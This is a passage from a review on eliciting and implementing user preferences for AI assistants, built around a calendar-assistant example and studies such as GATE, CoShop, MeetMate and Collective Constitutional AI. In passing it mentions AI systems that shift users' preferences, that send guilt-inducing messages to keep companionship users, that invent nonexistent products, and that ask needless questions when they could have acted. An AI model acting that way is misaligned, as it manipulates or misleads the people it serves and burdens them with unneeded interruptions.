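Here *x* is the state of the world, *θ* the person's preferences and *b* their beliefs. The next value of each depends on the current values of all three, the system's action *a*, and how the system presents that action, *m*. For example, the assistant might move the project call (*a*) and report this in a notification that disappears with one tap (*m*). The user may come to dislike reading reports (*θ*) and wrongly believe that the assistant makes no mistakes (*b*).

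The system should try to improve the person's well-being within five constraints:

- It should not create too much conflict between short-term wants and long-term commitments.
- The person should endorse the result when they look back on it.
- The system should change their preferences only so far and so fast, compared with a baseline such as minimal intervention.
- It should not make their factual beliefs less accurate.
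- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

The second constraint has a weakness. The person looks back with the preferences they have at the end, so someone whom the system has changed completely may endorse the change. The third constraint could prevent this, but it measures how much preferences change and ignores the reason. A user who reads the assistant's true success rate and switches from "ask" to "act" overnight might exceed the speed limit, while one who gradually stops checking over a year might not. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the baseline or the limits, and they present a theoretical framework without experiments.

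A powerful objection to treating influence as suspect is that every preference has been influenced by something. The March answer may reflect clumsy software, a film about robots or a colleague's bad experience. If influence were enough to discredit a preference, the developer would have to reject the March answer as well. Kanwal and Tran agree that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself. The objection defeats the claim that the earlier answer is better because nothing influenced it.

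Some influences on a preference give a developer less reason to follow it than others. Heathwood discusses Dorsey's example of Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last set of tests, or take a pill that permanently makes her prefer to stay a pilot. Dorsey hopes readers will find it imprudent to take the pill, even though Faith would then have the career she preferred. The pill changes what she wants without telling her anything about either career. A developer has less reason to follow a user's new preference if using the product changed it in the same way.

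### A procedure for resolving the difference

The following steps help a developer find out what kind of change has happened. Evidence supports some of them, while others depend on judgements about what counts as a good reason and how much risk is acceptable.

1. **Identify what the person learned.** Ask what changed their mind and compare their answer with the logs. If they say the assistant never makes mistakes, check whether it has made any, and whether they were still reading the reports. There is good evidence that people misjudge reliability, including the study of the email assistant. Which facts ought to matter to the person is a judgement.

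2. **Check whether accurate information alone produces the same change.** Randomly assign new people to use the assistant, to read what its users typically learn, or to do neither. Suppose 30 percent of the last group want it to act unasked, compared with 50 percent of those who used it. If 48 percent of the readers also want this, information explains most of the difference. If only 33 percent do, something else may be at work. The experiment can measure this gap for a group, but cannot show why one person changed. It is also a judgement to treat the gap as suspect. People do not fully absorb written figures, and some harmless changes, such as acquiring a taste for olives, come from experience rather than facts.

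3. **Ask the person to review both answers.** Give them the facts from the first step and have them write down what matters to them. Then show them both answers, without saying which came first, and ask which should apply. There is some evidence for this step, since Fumagalli cites experiments in which people were willing to revise inconsistent choices once they noticed the inconsistency. But *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that people rating AI responses did not notice when their preferences had been swapped, so they might defend whichever answer they believed was theirs. A user who may have become dependent could do the review after a voluntary break. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study in which people who lost access to Facebook reported greater well-being, although that does not show that a break improves judgement.

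4. **Limit irreversible actions until the disagreement is settled.** The assistant could move an internal meeting that is easy to move back, but would still have to ask before cancelling a supplier's visit. This is a judgement about risk. If the September answer is right, waiting costs a few minutes, whereas if the March answer is right, acting too soon could lose the supplier. The limits should be narrow and have a review date. Kanwal and Tran discuss a stricter rule from Carroll and colleagues, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction by every preference the person might have. Inaction always passes that test, so the rule would often recommend doing nothing.

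If the review does not settle the matter, the developer can let the user choose a setting that is easy to change. This is harder with AI companionship, because friendships can lapse outside the software, and that loss is difficult to reverse. An approval prompt cannot prevent it, but the developer can make it easy to take a break and can stop the system from sending messages that make users feel guilty for leaving.

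## Letting the system ask questions during elicitation

In mixed-initiative elicitation, both the person and the system can ask questions, give examples or make corrections, so the person doesn't have to anticipate every case alone. For example, if a calendar assistant asks whether a rule about outsiders also covers suppliers, the person can add an exception before the rule causes trouble.

An early example was also a calendar assistant. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), described LookOut, a system for scheduling and managing meetings. Lecture notes by Mutlu describe it as an email assistant that decided when to help. It therefore had to estimate whether someone reading a message wanted to schedule anything. Horvitz's approach was to weigh the expected costs and benefits of acting, which slides from UBC, the University of British Columbia, express as a formula.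 In simplified notation:

EU(act) = *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)

Here *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, and each *u* is the value of the result. The system does the same calculation for its other options and picks the best. Suppose an email proposes a meeting. If the user wants it in the diary, adding it saves 60 seconds and asking first saves 40. If the user doesn't want it, adding it wastes 60 seconds and asking wastes 10. Doing nothing has a value of zero. The system should do nothing if *p* is below 20 percent, add the meeting if *p* is above about 71 percent, and ask in between.

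People can also volunteer preferences when they have something to react to. In example-critiquing, a program shows a few options from a large collection and uses the user's criticisms to gradually build a model of what they want. In *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011) added options chosen to bring out preferences the user might have but had not mentioned. In tests with simulated and real users, these suggestions led people to state more preferences and improved their chance of finding their favourite item by 78 percent in the best case. Similarly, a calendar user who sees a proposal to move the supplier meeting to seven in the evening might add that they never want evening meetings.

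### What a question is worth

A question during elicitation can affect many later decisions. Its value is the expected improvement in those decisions minus the burden of asking. A question isn't worth asking if no possible answer would change what the system does.

Suppose the calendar assistant always picks the right meeting to move, so its only possible mistake is moving one without permission. As before, approving a move takes one minute and sorting out an unwanted move takes twenty. The assistant predicts ten clashes involving supplier meetings this year. Based on other users' answers, it estimates a 60 percent chance that this user would let it move those meetings without asking.

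Without knowing the user's preference, the assistant should request approval every time, which takes ten minutes in total. Moving all ten talks without asking would lose an average of 80 minutes (0.4 × 10 × 20). If the assistant asks about suppliers now and gets an accurate answer, it has a 60 percent chance of being able to skip all ten requests, so the expected time falls to four minutes. This saves six minutes, or five after subtracting a minute for the question. The table compares this with three other questions.

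| "May I move this without asking?" | Clashes a year | Chance of "yes" | Cost without the answer | Cost with the answer | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weekly project call | 30 | 97% | 18 min | 0.9 min | 16.1 min |
| A talk with a supplier | 10 | 60% | 10 min | 4 min | 5 min |
| A meeting on a public holiday | 1 | 60% | 1 min | 0.4 min | −0.4 min |
| A meeting with the biggest customer | 10 | 2% | 10 min | 9.8 min | −0.8 min |

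The most valuable question is about the project call, even though the assistant is almost sure of the answer, because it covers 30 clashes and a wrong guess would have serious consequences. A system that asked only about what it was least sure of would ask a different question first.

The calculation also depends on people answering accurately, and articulation errors can make even a question about the right thing worthless. Suppose one answer in ten to the supplier question doesn't match what the person wants. After a "yes", there is still a 7 percent chance that the user would object, so each unapproved move wastes an average of 1.4 minutes, more than the minute it takes to request approval. The assistant should then keep requesting approval whatever the user answers, so asking the question wastes a minute.

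### GATE

Few systems can do this calculation, because they would need probabilities for everything a user might want. It is simpler to instruct a language model to ask whatever seems most informative. Li, Tamkin and colleagues called this generative active task elicitation (GATE) in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023; revised 2025). They define a good method as one that balances accurate predictions of a person's decisions against the effort the person spends, but GATE does not calculate that balance when it picks a question.

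Li and colleagues had GPT-4 question people in three ways. Some participants got open questions, such as what their hobbies were and why they liked them. Others got yes-or-no questions, such as whether they enjoyed articles about health. The rest judged invented edge cases, such as whether they would read a particular article about fusion cuisine. Each person answered for up to five minutes, then made decisions about a separate set of cases.

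| Domain | Decisions participants made afterwards | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Content recommendation | Whether they would like to read each of 16 articles | 183 |
| Moral reasoning | Whether stealing a loaf of bread was acceptable in 28 situations | 121 |
| Email validation | Whether 54 strings looked like well-formed email addresses | 84 |

In all three domains, another group wrote a prompt describing their preferences, also for up to five minutes. Content recommendation had two more comparison groups, who labelled real articles. A program chose the articles at random for one group and to cover a range of topics for the other. Each combination of method and domain had between 19 and 31 people.

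GPT-4 then read each person's answers, prompt or labels and estimated the probability that they would say "yes" to each case. If it gave a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said "yes" and 0.2 when they said "no". The researchers measured how much this score exceeded GPT-4's score with no information about the person. Their main measure was the area under the curve of this improvement over the five minutes, which favors methods that improve predictions early.

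On that measure, open questions did significantly better than every alternative in content recommendation and better than prompts in email validation. In moral reasoning, they only matched prompts. Li and colleagues show the size of these gains in charts, not in the text. The 2023 version also reports that GATE beat prompts in seven of ten settings on the main measure and in six of ten on the final score, although three kinds of question in three domains make only nine settings. Yes-or-no questions beat prompts in every domain, but not significantly in moral reasoning.

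Part of the advantage came from speed. After the full five minutes, GATE was still generally ahead, but the differences were less often significant, and Li and colleagues think that further questions may not have been worthwhile. The result also depended somewhat on which model made the predictions. When GPT-4o made predictions from the same conversations, open questions kept their lead in content recommendation but fell behind in email validation. GPT-4o seemed to take careless answers more literally. One person said an address didn't need a full stop after the @ sign, and GPT-4o wrongly predicted that they would reject "user@domain.edu".

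Participants generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and often less so, especially with yes-or-no questions and edge cases. People who wrote prompts overestimated how much they had covered. In content recommendation, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test articles and 3.9 afterwards. One person's choices also contradicted what they had written. They wrote that email addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

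GATE shows that a few minutes of questions can help a model predict a person's decisions about hypothetical cases immediately afterwards. It did not test whether people would be satisfied with a system that acted on those predictions, or whether they would give the same answers after using it. The decisions had no consequences, and the email task measured what people believed an address looks like, not what they wanted. For a calendar assistant, the study supports asking questions before release, but not letting the assistant move meetings based on the answers.

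### Questions people cannot answer yet

GATE relied on instructions alone, but developers can also train a model to ask good questions in a sensible order. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) started with complete profiles of people's taste in films and removed one piece of information at a time, beginning with the most specific. They trained a model to ask the question that would recover each missing piece. The model learned to ask about genres before directors, and so recovered more of the profile. However, another language model played the users and looked up its answers in the complete profile. The method therefore assumes that people already have preferences and only need to be asked about them.

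Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, reject that assumption. Someone who has never heard of lug depth (the depth of the tread on a hiking boot) can't say how much of it they want. Their model of users, CoPref, divides features into three kinds, borrowed from economics. People can state a preference about "search" features, such as price, immediately. They need to see examples before they can judge "experience" features, and need an explanation to judge "credence" features, such as the difference between two similar fabrics.

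To test the model, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. For each feature, participants could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody answered all ten questions without help. People stated a preference 85 percent of the time after seeing examples and 75 percent of the time after getting an explanation. But any written preference counted as a success, so people may have formed some preferences on the spot, and their answers may not predict what they would buy.

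The researchers then built CoShop, a test in which a language model acts as a shopping assistant for a simulated customer. Each customer's target is a garment, film or book that a real person bought or rated highly. The customer starts out knowing only a few of their own preferences and gains others when the assistant asks about, shows or explains the right features. After at most five turns, the assistant searches the catalogue and recommends five items, and the customer picks one. The test counts only the exact target as correct.

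The highest score by any of the five models was 56 percent, which GPT-5.2 reached with clothes, although it often ended conversations before using all the available turns. It scored 21 percent with films and 6 percent with books, where the best scores by any model were 46 and 20 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94 percent across the three domains when it received the customer's full preferences at the start, compared with 28 percent in the normal test, so searching the catalogue was not the main difficulty.

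The assistants asked many questions and showed examples, but hardly ever explained technical features. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked customers to confirm something they had already made clear. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of its examples with complete ones, its average score rose from 36 to 46 percent, which suggests that describing the options more fully helps.

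These scores probably understate how useful plain questions are with real people. The simulated customers follow CoPref's rules, and the researchers used past purchases to infer what each customer could answer. As a result, no simulated customer could say whether they wanted a waterproof garment without seeing an example, or name a favourite author without an explanation. The software correctly identified which features a question was about only 74 percent of the time. A real shopper might also be just as happy with a similar sweater, which CoShop would count as a failure. The human study is therefore better evidence that people need help, although it is small and covers a single product.

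### When a question is also a demonstration

Letting the system ask questions can teach people what it can do, which conflicts with the aim of asking them before they have seen it. Suppose the calendar assistant asks, "May I move a talk if the supplier has already rescheduled twice?" The respondent learns that the assistant can keep track of who reschedules. If the assistant adds a made-up log of such a move, the respondent also sees how it might behave. By the tenth question, the respondent may have a fairly detailed picture of the system.

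Some teaching is harmless in this respect, such as telling the respondent that suppliers charge for late cancellations, because it gives them no information about the assistant. But explaining what the assistant can do, or showing it at work, partly demonstrates the system. If the respondent's answer changes as a result, the change isn't evidence of an articulation error.

The researcher should therefore save each answer before giving any help, ask again afterwards, and keep the exact text of the explanation or example. It's safer to write the explanations and examples in advance than to let a language model improvise them. In 47 percent of CoShop conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 described products that did not exist. If a calendar assistant made up abilities in the same way, the researcher would collect preferences about a system that won't be built.

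Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, built questions into a working product. Their software generates an interface for a task, such as planning an event, and can add twelve kinds of prompt for feedback. These include questions before the interface appears, rough sketches, empty slots, and marks that offer alternatives to part of the design. Twelve people each used it for three tasks and acted on 139 of the 330 prompts they saw.

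Participants rated 169 of the preferences that came up and reported that 63 percent had emerged from seeing a prompt, while the rest had already been on their minds. One participant said they would probably have been satisfied with the original interface if they had not seen the alternatives. These results fit the idea behind example-critiquing, but they rely on people's own accounts of where their preferences came from, and the study had no comparison group without prompts. Participants were also reacting to a real interface, so we can't tell from these preferences what they would have wanted before seeing it.

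### Less checking after being asked

A system that asks good questions may make people less careful with what it produces next. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people, who each used an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Each decision had three firm requirements. Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before seeing the recommendation, and the others went straight to it.

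Two of each person's three recommendations broke one requirement. For example, someone might say they wanted to install the lock themselves, and the assistant would recommend one they could install but that arrived a week after the deadline. Because the lock fit the person's answer, they could spot the problem only by checking the recommendation against the original requirements.

| | No questions | Asked questions |
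|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Described the fault in a request for changes | 38% | 30% |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether being asked questions makes people worse at detecting broken requirements overall. The data are compatible with both a drop of about 18 points and a slight improvement.

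The evidence of an effect is stronger within the group that answered questions. They described the fault 23 percent of the time when it was in a part of the decision they had been asked about, and 37 percent of the time when it was in the part they had not been asked about. The second figure is almost the same as for people who were asked nothing. Being asked about installation may have made people feel that it had been dealt with.

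But the questions may not be the whole explanation. The parts people had been asked about matched their preferences, while the other part followed a preference chosen at random. People may have looked harder at that part because it suited them less. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations. The questions also had a clear benefit, since requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19 to 11 percent of recommendations.

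For a developer, knowing where the faults go unnoticed matters more than knowing the cause. If the calendar assistant interviews a user about suppliers and then drafts a rule, the user may approve the part about suppliers too quickly. The assistant could show the user's original requirements next to the draft, and the team could test the supplier part on new clashes before relying on the approval.

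### Leading questions and fatigue

A question can also push people towards an answer. "Shall I save you time by moving these automatically?" invites a "yes", and a system that writes its own questions may produce hundreds like it without anyone checking them. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 79 percent of the choices people made in response to prompts were alternatives the system had offered. Those options may have steered people's choices, but may also have been good, or easier to click than to replace.

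Li and colleagues looked for such an influence in GATE. They compared the decisions of people whom GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had written prompts, and found no overall difference in how often the two groups answered "yes". This is reassuring about GPT-4's questions in those domains, but the study could have missed a modest shift because the groups were small, and shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

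A system's choice of topic can also distort the result. When Li and colleagues used a different model, Mixtral, it learned that one person liked post-apocalyptic fiction and asked about little else. After more than ten turns, the person asked to talk about running instead, and Mixtral then asked about running as preparation for emergencies. Someone reading only the answers might conclude that this person cared mainly about disasters.

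Zheng and colleagues' questions are a better example to follow. Each offered two options and gave a benefit and a drawback of each. A calendar team could do the same, add "something else" and "no view", and vary the order of the options. To measure any remaining influence the system's questions have on respondents, the team could give half of them those questions and half a fixed, neutral set, then ask everyone to resolve the same new calendar clashes.

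The evidence on fatigue is also indirect. Kim and colleagues found that people acted on 24 percent of prompts when they first appeared, but on only 13 to 15 percent when ignored prompts appeared again. The drop may not reflect fatigue, because people had already passed over the repeated prompts once, so these were probably less interesting. People also rated the prompts they ignored as just as welcome as those they used, so ignoring a prompt didn't mean they disliked it. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who answered two questions per decision rated the extra effort at only 2.8 out of 7, but that is weak evidence of how they would feel after twenty.

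People may also differ in how many questions they want. Kim and colleagues report that differences between people accounted for 43 percent of the variation in how welcome the prompts were, and differences between tasks for 4 percent. The comparison is misleading because, with twelve people and three tasks, chance alone would produce about 31 and 6 percent. None of the differences was statistically significant. The study is therefore weak evidence that each person has a fixed preference, though letting users choose how often the assistant asks is still sensible.

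The system can use the value of a question to decide when to stop asking. In the calendar example, the assistant should ask about the project call and then the supplier, but skip the other two questions because answering them takes more effort than they are likely to save. If each further question is more tiring than the last, the assistant should raise its estimate of that effort each time. The team can check for fatigue by asking the questions in a different random order for each person. If answers to the same question predict later choices less well when the question is asked near the end, the interview is too long.

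## Testing answers for consistency and turning them into instructions

Even after a good interview, a person's answers may contradict one another or be too vague for an assistant to follow. A team can test for contradictions in three ways:

- **Repetition:** ask the same question some days later and see whether the answer is the same.
- **Cycles:** have the person choose between actions two at a time, and see whether the choices fit a ranking. They don't if the person prefers a question to silence, silence to an unapproved move, and an unapproved move to a question.
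- **Rules and cases:** compare a general rule with decisions about particular clashes, as when measuring articulation error.

Some test cases should put two of the person's rules in conflict. For example, someone may want to keep Fridays free and never move a customer meeting, and not notice that these rules can conflict until a customer books a Friday.

### Counting cycles

With five possible actions for the calendar assistant, there are ten pairs to choose between. Suppose someone's choices are as follows.

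| Action | Preferred to | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a new time for approval | All four others | 4 |
| Move one meeting and report it | Ask, notify | 2 |
| Ask which meeting to move | Notify, stay silent | 2 |
| Notify | Stay silent | 1 |
| Stay silent | Move and report | 1 |

Five actions also form ten groups of three. In a group without a cycle, one action beats the other two. An action with *w* wins beats both others in *w*(*w* − 1)/2 groups, so the number of groups without a cycle is 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8. The other two groups are circular triads. One consists of asking, silence and moving, and the other of notifying, silence and moving.

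Five actions can produce at most five circular triads. Kendall's coefficient of consistence, named after the statistician Maurice Kendall, compares the actual number with this maximum:

1 − 2/5 = 0.6

A coefficient of 1 means that the choices fit a ranking perfectly, but 0.6 is weak evidence of a ranking. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would average 0.5 and would score 0.6 or more about 47 percent of the time. Someone with a firm ranking who slipped on one choice in ten would average 0.82. Repeating the ten choices for several clashes makes random answers easier to detect. Across four clashes, a person choosing at random would average 0.8 or more only about 3 percent of the time.

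The coefficient also doesn't show how many answers need attention. Both cycles above depend on the choice of silence over "move and report". If the person reversed that choice, all ten answers would fit one ranking. The team should ask about that pair again before concluding that the person has no clear preferences.

A remaining cycle may mean that the person finds the options about equally good. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) summarises research showing that people's cycles mostly involve options of nearly equal value, and that serious ones are rare once researchers allow for random error. A cycle among nearly equal options does little harm, because the person would be about as happy with any of them.

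### Whether a system's questions improve consistency

A system that asks its own questions could point out a cycle as soon as it appears, or ask about the customer who books a Friday. But none of the studies of such systems described earlier, including GATE and CoShop, measured whether people's answers became more consistent. They measured outcomes such as prediction accuracy.

GATE comes closest to testing consistency, because it used people's general answers to predict their decisions about particular cases. But the predictions may have improved because the questions collected more information, not because people contradicted themselves less.

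To test this directly, a team could randomly assign people to write their rules alone or with questions from the system. A week later, everyone would answer the same comparisons and some new clashes without help. The new clashes matter because pointing out a contradiction can remove it from the record without making the person's other answers more consistent. The team should also ask whether people still agree with their rules, since someone who habitually answers "ask me" would pass all three tests.

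### When a model fills in missing answers

Developers might have a language model answer the questions a person skipped. Ford and colleagues tested whether such answers are consistent with each other. They gave six models short descriptions of what someone wanted from a flight, apartment or hotel, then asked for the most that person would pay for an item. They also showed the models two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to find both offers equally attractive.

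Suppose a model answers that someone would pay up to $400 for flight A and $340 for flight B. If both cost $300, the price of B would have to fall by $60 to make it as good a deal as A. If the model gives a different figure when asked to compare the flights directly, no single set of values fits all its answers.

The researchers asked each model the same 300 questions 15 times to separate lasting contradictions from random variation. They analysed the answers in nine groups. For five models, no set of values fitted the answers in any group. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, no set of values fitted the answers in four of the groups. Even the best-fitting values missed the answers about hotels by between 19 and 45 percent of the typical price, depending on the model. For flights and apartments, the error was between 2 and 6 percent.

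This test is demanding because the amounts have to match as well as the ranking. Answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers in only one to six of 48 comparisons per model. When the researchers compared a direct answer about two offers with the sum of answers along a path between them, clear reversals were even rarer, at zero to four out of 96. The study had no human participants, so it does not show whether people would have been more consistent.

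But even an occasional reversal can add a contradiction that the person never expressed. Suppose a user prefers a proposed time to a question and a question to silence, but skips the comparison between a proposed time and silence. If a model fills the gap with "silence", it creates a cycle. The models in the audit received a description of the person but none of the earlier answers, so they could not check for cycles. A team that fills gaps should give the model the person's other answers, label the additions, and calculate the coefficient with and without them. If a missing answer would change what the assistant does, asking the person is safer.

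### What makes a preference implementable

A person's answers can be consistent and still be unusable as instructions for an assistant. To be implementable, a preference must name the situation that triggers it, the action to take, any exceptions, and which rule has priority in a conflict. The system must also be able to detect those conditions and take that action.

"Don't bother me with small things" meets almost none of these conditions. The table shows how a user might revise it.

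| What the rule needs | What the user adds | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A situation | "Small things" are clashes that involve a minor internal meeting | Whether to leave the meeting or move it |
| An action | Move it and tell me in the evening | What to do if my manager is coming |
| Exceptions | Ask first if my manager is invited or either meeting is today | What to do if a supplier is also invited |
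| A priority | My rule about outsiders comes first | How to recognise a minor meeting |
| Something the system can detect | "Minor" means weekly, with at most eight people invited | Where to move it |
| Something the system can do | Find a later time that week when everyone is free, or ask if there isn't one | What to do if both meetings are minor |

The finished rule might read:

> When two meetings overlap and only one is a weekly internal meeting with at most eight people, move that one to a later time in the same week when everyone invited is free. List the change in my evening summary. Ask me first if my manager is invited to it, if either meeting is today, or if no such time exists. If anyone from outside the company is invited to it, follow my rule about outsiders instead.

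If the project call has eight people or fewer, the assistant can now move it and leave the supplier talk where it is. The rule doesn't cover a clash between two minor meetings, so the assistant also needs a default, such as asking the user.

The drafter could have chosen differently for each addition. The user may have used "don't bother me" to mean "don't interrupt me during the day", in which case a question in the evening would have been fine. The drafter should ask the user about each choice instead of guessing.

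### Turning scheduling requests into constraints

Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *I Want It That Way*, built a scheduling system that does part of this translation. They first had 64 people at a large technology company describe what they wanted when scheduling 114 real meetings. Of the initial requests, 57 percent left out the meeting's length and 28 percent left out the time frame. People then expressed 211 preferences, just over half of them about the day or time. Many preferences depended on facts missing from the calendar, such as when someone had to collect a child.

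The system, MeetMate, lets people type preferences in a chat. A language model turns each one into a short program that checks whether a possible meeting time satisfies it, and puts it in a priority list. In one example, a request with the word "need" goes to the top of the list, while the same request with "if possible" goes fourth. Ordinary software then gives each possible time *t* a score:

score(*t*) = *w*₁*f*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*t*) + *w*₃*f*₃(*t*) + …

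Each *f* is 1 if the time satisfies that preference and 0 otherwise, and each *w* is a weight. MeetMate sets the weights so that a higher preference always outweighs all those below it combined. With three preferences, weights of 4, 2 and 1 would do this, because 4 is more than 2 + 1.

Before adding a preference, MeetMate checks whether it has the information it needs. For example, it should turn down a request to meet on a sunny day because it cannot look up the weather. In tests based on the preferences people had described, GPT-4 made this judgement correctly about 80 percent of the time. It did better at writing programs for preferences the researchers had already judged feasible. About 96 percent of the meeting times its programs accepted were correct, and the programs found 94 percent of the acceptable times. Current models may do better, but a team should still test separately whether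 its assistant can recognise requests it cannot carry out.

MeetMate handles one meeting at a time, so its users do not have to specify when a standing rule applies. They also cannot see the priority list. A user who writes "I need lunch at one, and the supplier should be there if possible" may not realise they have ranked lunch above the supplier. An assistant with standing rules should show users this order and let them change it.

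### When to act, ask or relax a constraint

A precise rule can still leave out something the assistant needs, or make a request impossible. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, define what a system should do in each case:

- **Act** if at least one action is acceptable whatever the missing preference turns out to be. If the supplier can only come on Thursday, the assistant needn't ask whether the user would rather meet on Tuesday.
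- **Ask** if every possible preference can be satisfied, but no single action satisfies them all. If the supplier can come on either day and the user's preference decides between them, the assistant needs to know it.
- **Relax** a constraint if no action satisfies all of them. If the supplier can only come on Friday and the user has ruled out Fridays, the assistant should propose the smallest change the user permits.

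The researchers tested four models on 4,320 problems, including meeting scheduling. The problems came in pairs that differed in whether the model needed to ask or relax a constraint. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, chose correctly 93 percent of the time, but got both problems in a pair right only 86 percent of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 came when it could have acted without doing either, as did 468 of Claude 5 Sonnet's 551 errors. This mistake would annoy someone who has just asked an assistant not to bother them with small things.

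Astra's complete responses, including the action, question or proposed change, passed the researchers' checks only 51 percent of the time. The instructions caused many of the failures. In all 720 problems that required relaxing a constraint, Astra chose correctly but didn't put the resulting action where the software checked for it. When the researchers tried instructions on half of the problems that spelled out what each answer had to contain, the pass rate rose from 51 to 94 percent.

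The accuracy of Astra's decisions also rose, from 92.6 to 94.6 percent with the explicit instructions and to 97.6 percent when Astra also had to give evidence, such as which actions would be acceptable under each possible preference. A team building a calendar assistant could require it to list those actions before it asks a question.

These problems had exact solutions and only one source of uncertainty at a time, so real requests will be harder. The definition also doesn't account for how much a question matters. Under it, the assistant should ask even if one answer is very unlikely or the user would barely notice the difference, although the earlier calculation of a question's value would often favor not asking in those cases.

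### From public votes to a trained model

A user can correct the rules for their own calendar, but the rules for a public chatbot affect people who want different things. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) collected rules from the US public and trained a language model on them. They used Constitutional AI, in which a model judges possible responses against a written list of principles called a constitution.

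1. They recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on rules and could add their own, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes.
2. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and rules that this kind of training could not put into practice, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". This left 275 statements.
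3. Software divided the voters into two groups with similar opinions. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other.
4. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution that Anthropic used for its Claude models. They merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that".
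5. They trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

The cut-off turned out to be a score of 0.723. A rule supported by 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other would have scored 0.72 and just missed it. A different target for the number of ideas would have produced a different constitution, so the votes alone did not determine the result.

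The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias than the other model in all nine social categories of a standard test. The two models scored about the same in mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 percent) and general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 percent), and human raters found them about equally helpful. The models' harm scores from the raters differed by 22 points, but the paper labels this measure "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

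None of these tests measured how closely either model followed its constitution, though the rules seemed to have some effect. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, and when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on it explained why the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer. But the evaluation used standard tests and separately recruited raters, so it does not show whether the voters would have recognised this behaviour as what they had asked for.

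### Rules that different readers apply differently

A rule such as "Choose the response that is most respectful" doesn't specify when it applies, what the exceptions are, or what to do if the respectful answer is less honest. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) argues that many such principles are too vague or contradictory to apply uniformly, and criticises phrases from the public exercise such as "most worthwhile" and "most acceptable". Courts and government agencies can clarify a vague law, but a model in training has to interpret a vague principle by itself.

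Their experiment used 56 rules from Claude's published constitution, not from the public constitution. Five language models judged whether responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one disagreed in more than 85 percent of them.

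These figures may overstate the disagreement, because one dissenting model is enough for a case to be counted. If five models each independently gave the usual answer 85 percent of the time, at least one would differ in about 56 percent of cases. The rules also did not say when they applied. Many of the conversations probably had little to do with humanity's benefit, and the models may have disagreed about whether the rule applied.

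He and colleagues found that telling all the models to interpret a rule in the same way, for example narrowly or broadly, often reduced disagreement. They also had a model rewrite five of the rules, and scored each version by applying it under 12 interpretations. The score was 0 if all 12 led to the same judgement and 1 if they were evenly split. The average score fell from 0.265 to 0.027 when a rule to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty was changed to "not promote or condone" it.

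The new wording is easier to apply, but it requires less. A neutral description of torture neither promotes nor opposes it. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected changes saw no substantial shift in meaning, though someone who had voted for the original rule might disagree. Similarly, a team could make every model apply "Don't bother me with small things" the same way by changing it to "Never contact me". He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgements do not guarantee that a rule still expresses what its author intended.

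### Judging responses instead of writing rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise that started with responses instead of rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries read requests for which the best answer was a matter of opinion. They ranked four possible responses to each and explained their choices. They did not have to read the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave.

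A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec and agreed with participants about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure is only partly evidence that people agreed with the document, because the model had learned from human preferences in earlier training and may have agreed with participants even where the text was vague.

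OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec. In one approach, a model wrote the proposals and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher wrote them after reading people's answers. For example, the researcher noticed that people would want a response to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated approach missed this preference. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals and postponed or rejected others.

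Judging responses spares people from imagining every situation, but a single choice can fit several rules. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes two replies to a message full of made-up words. Both asked for clarification, and the preferred one was longer. A researcher might infer that people want more detail, but the written reasons for the choice show that the shorter reply seemed dismissive.

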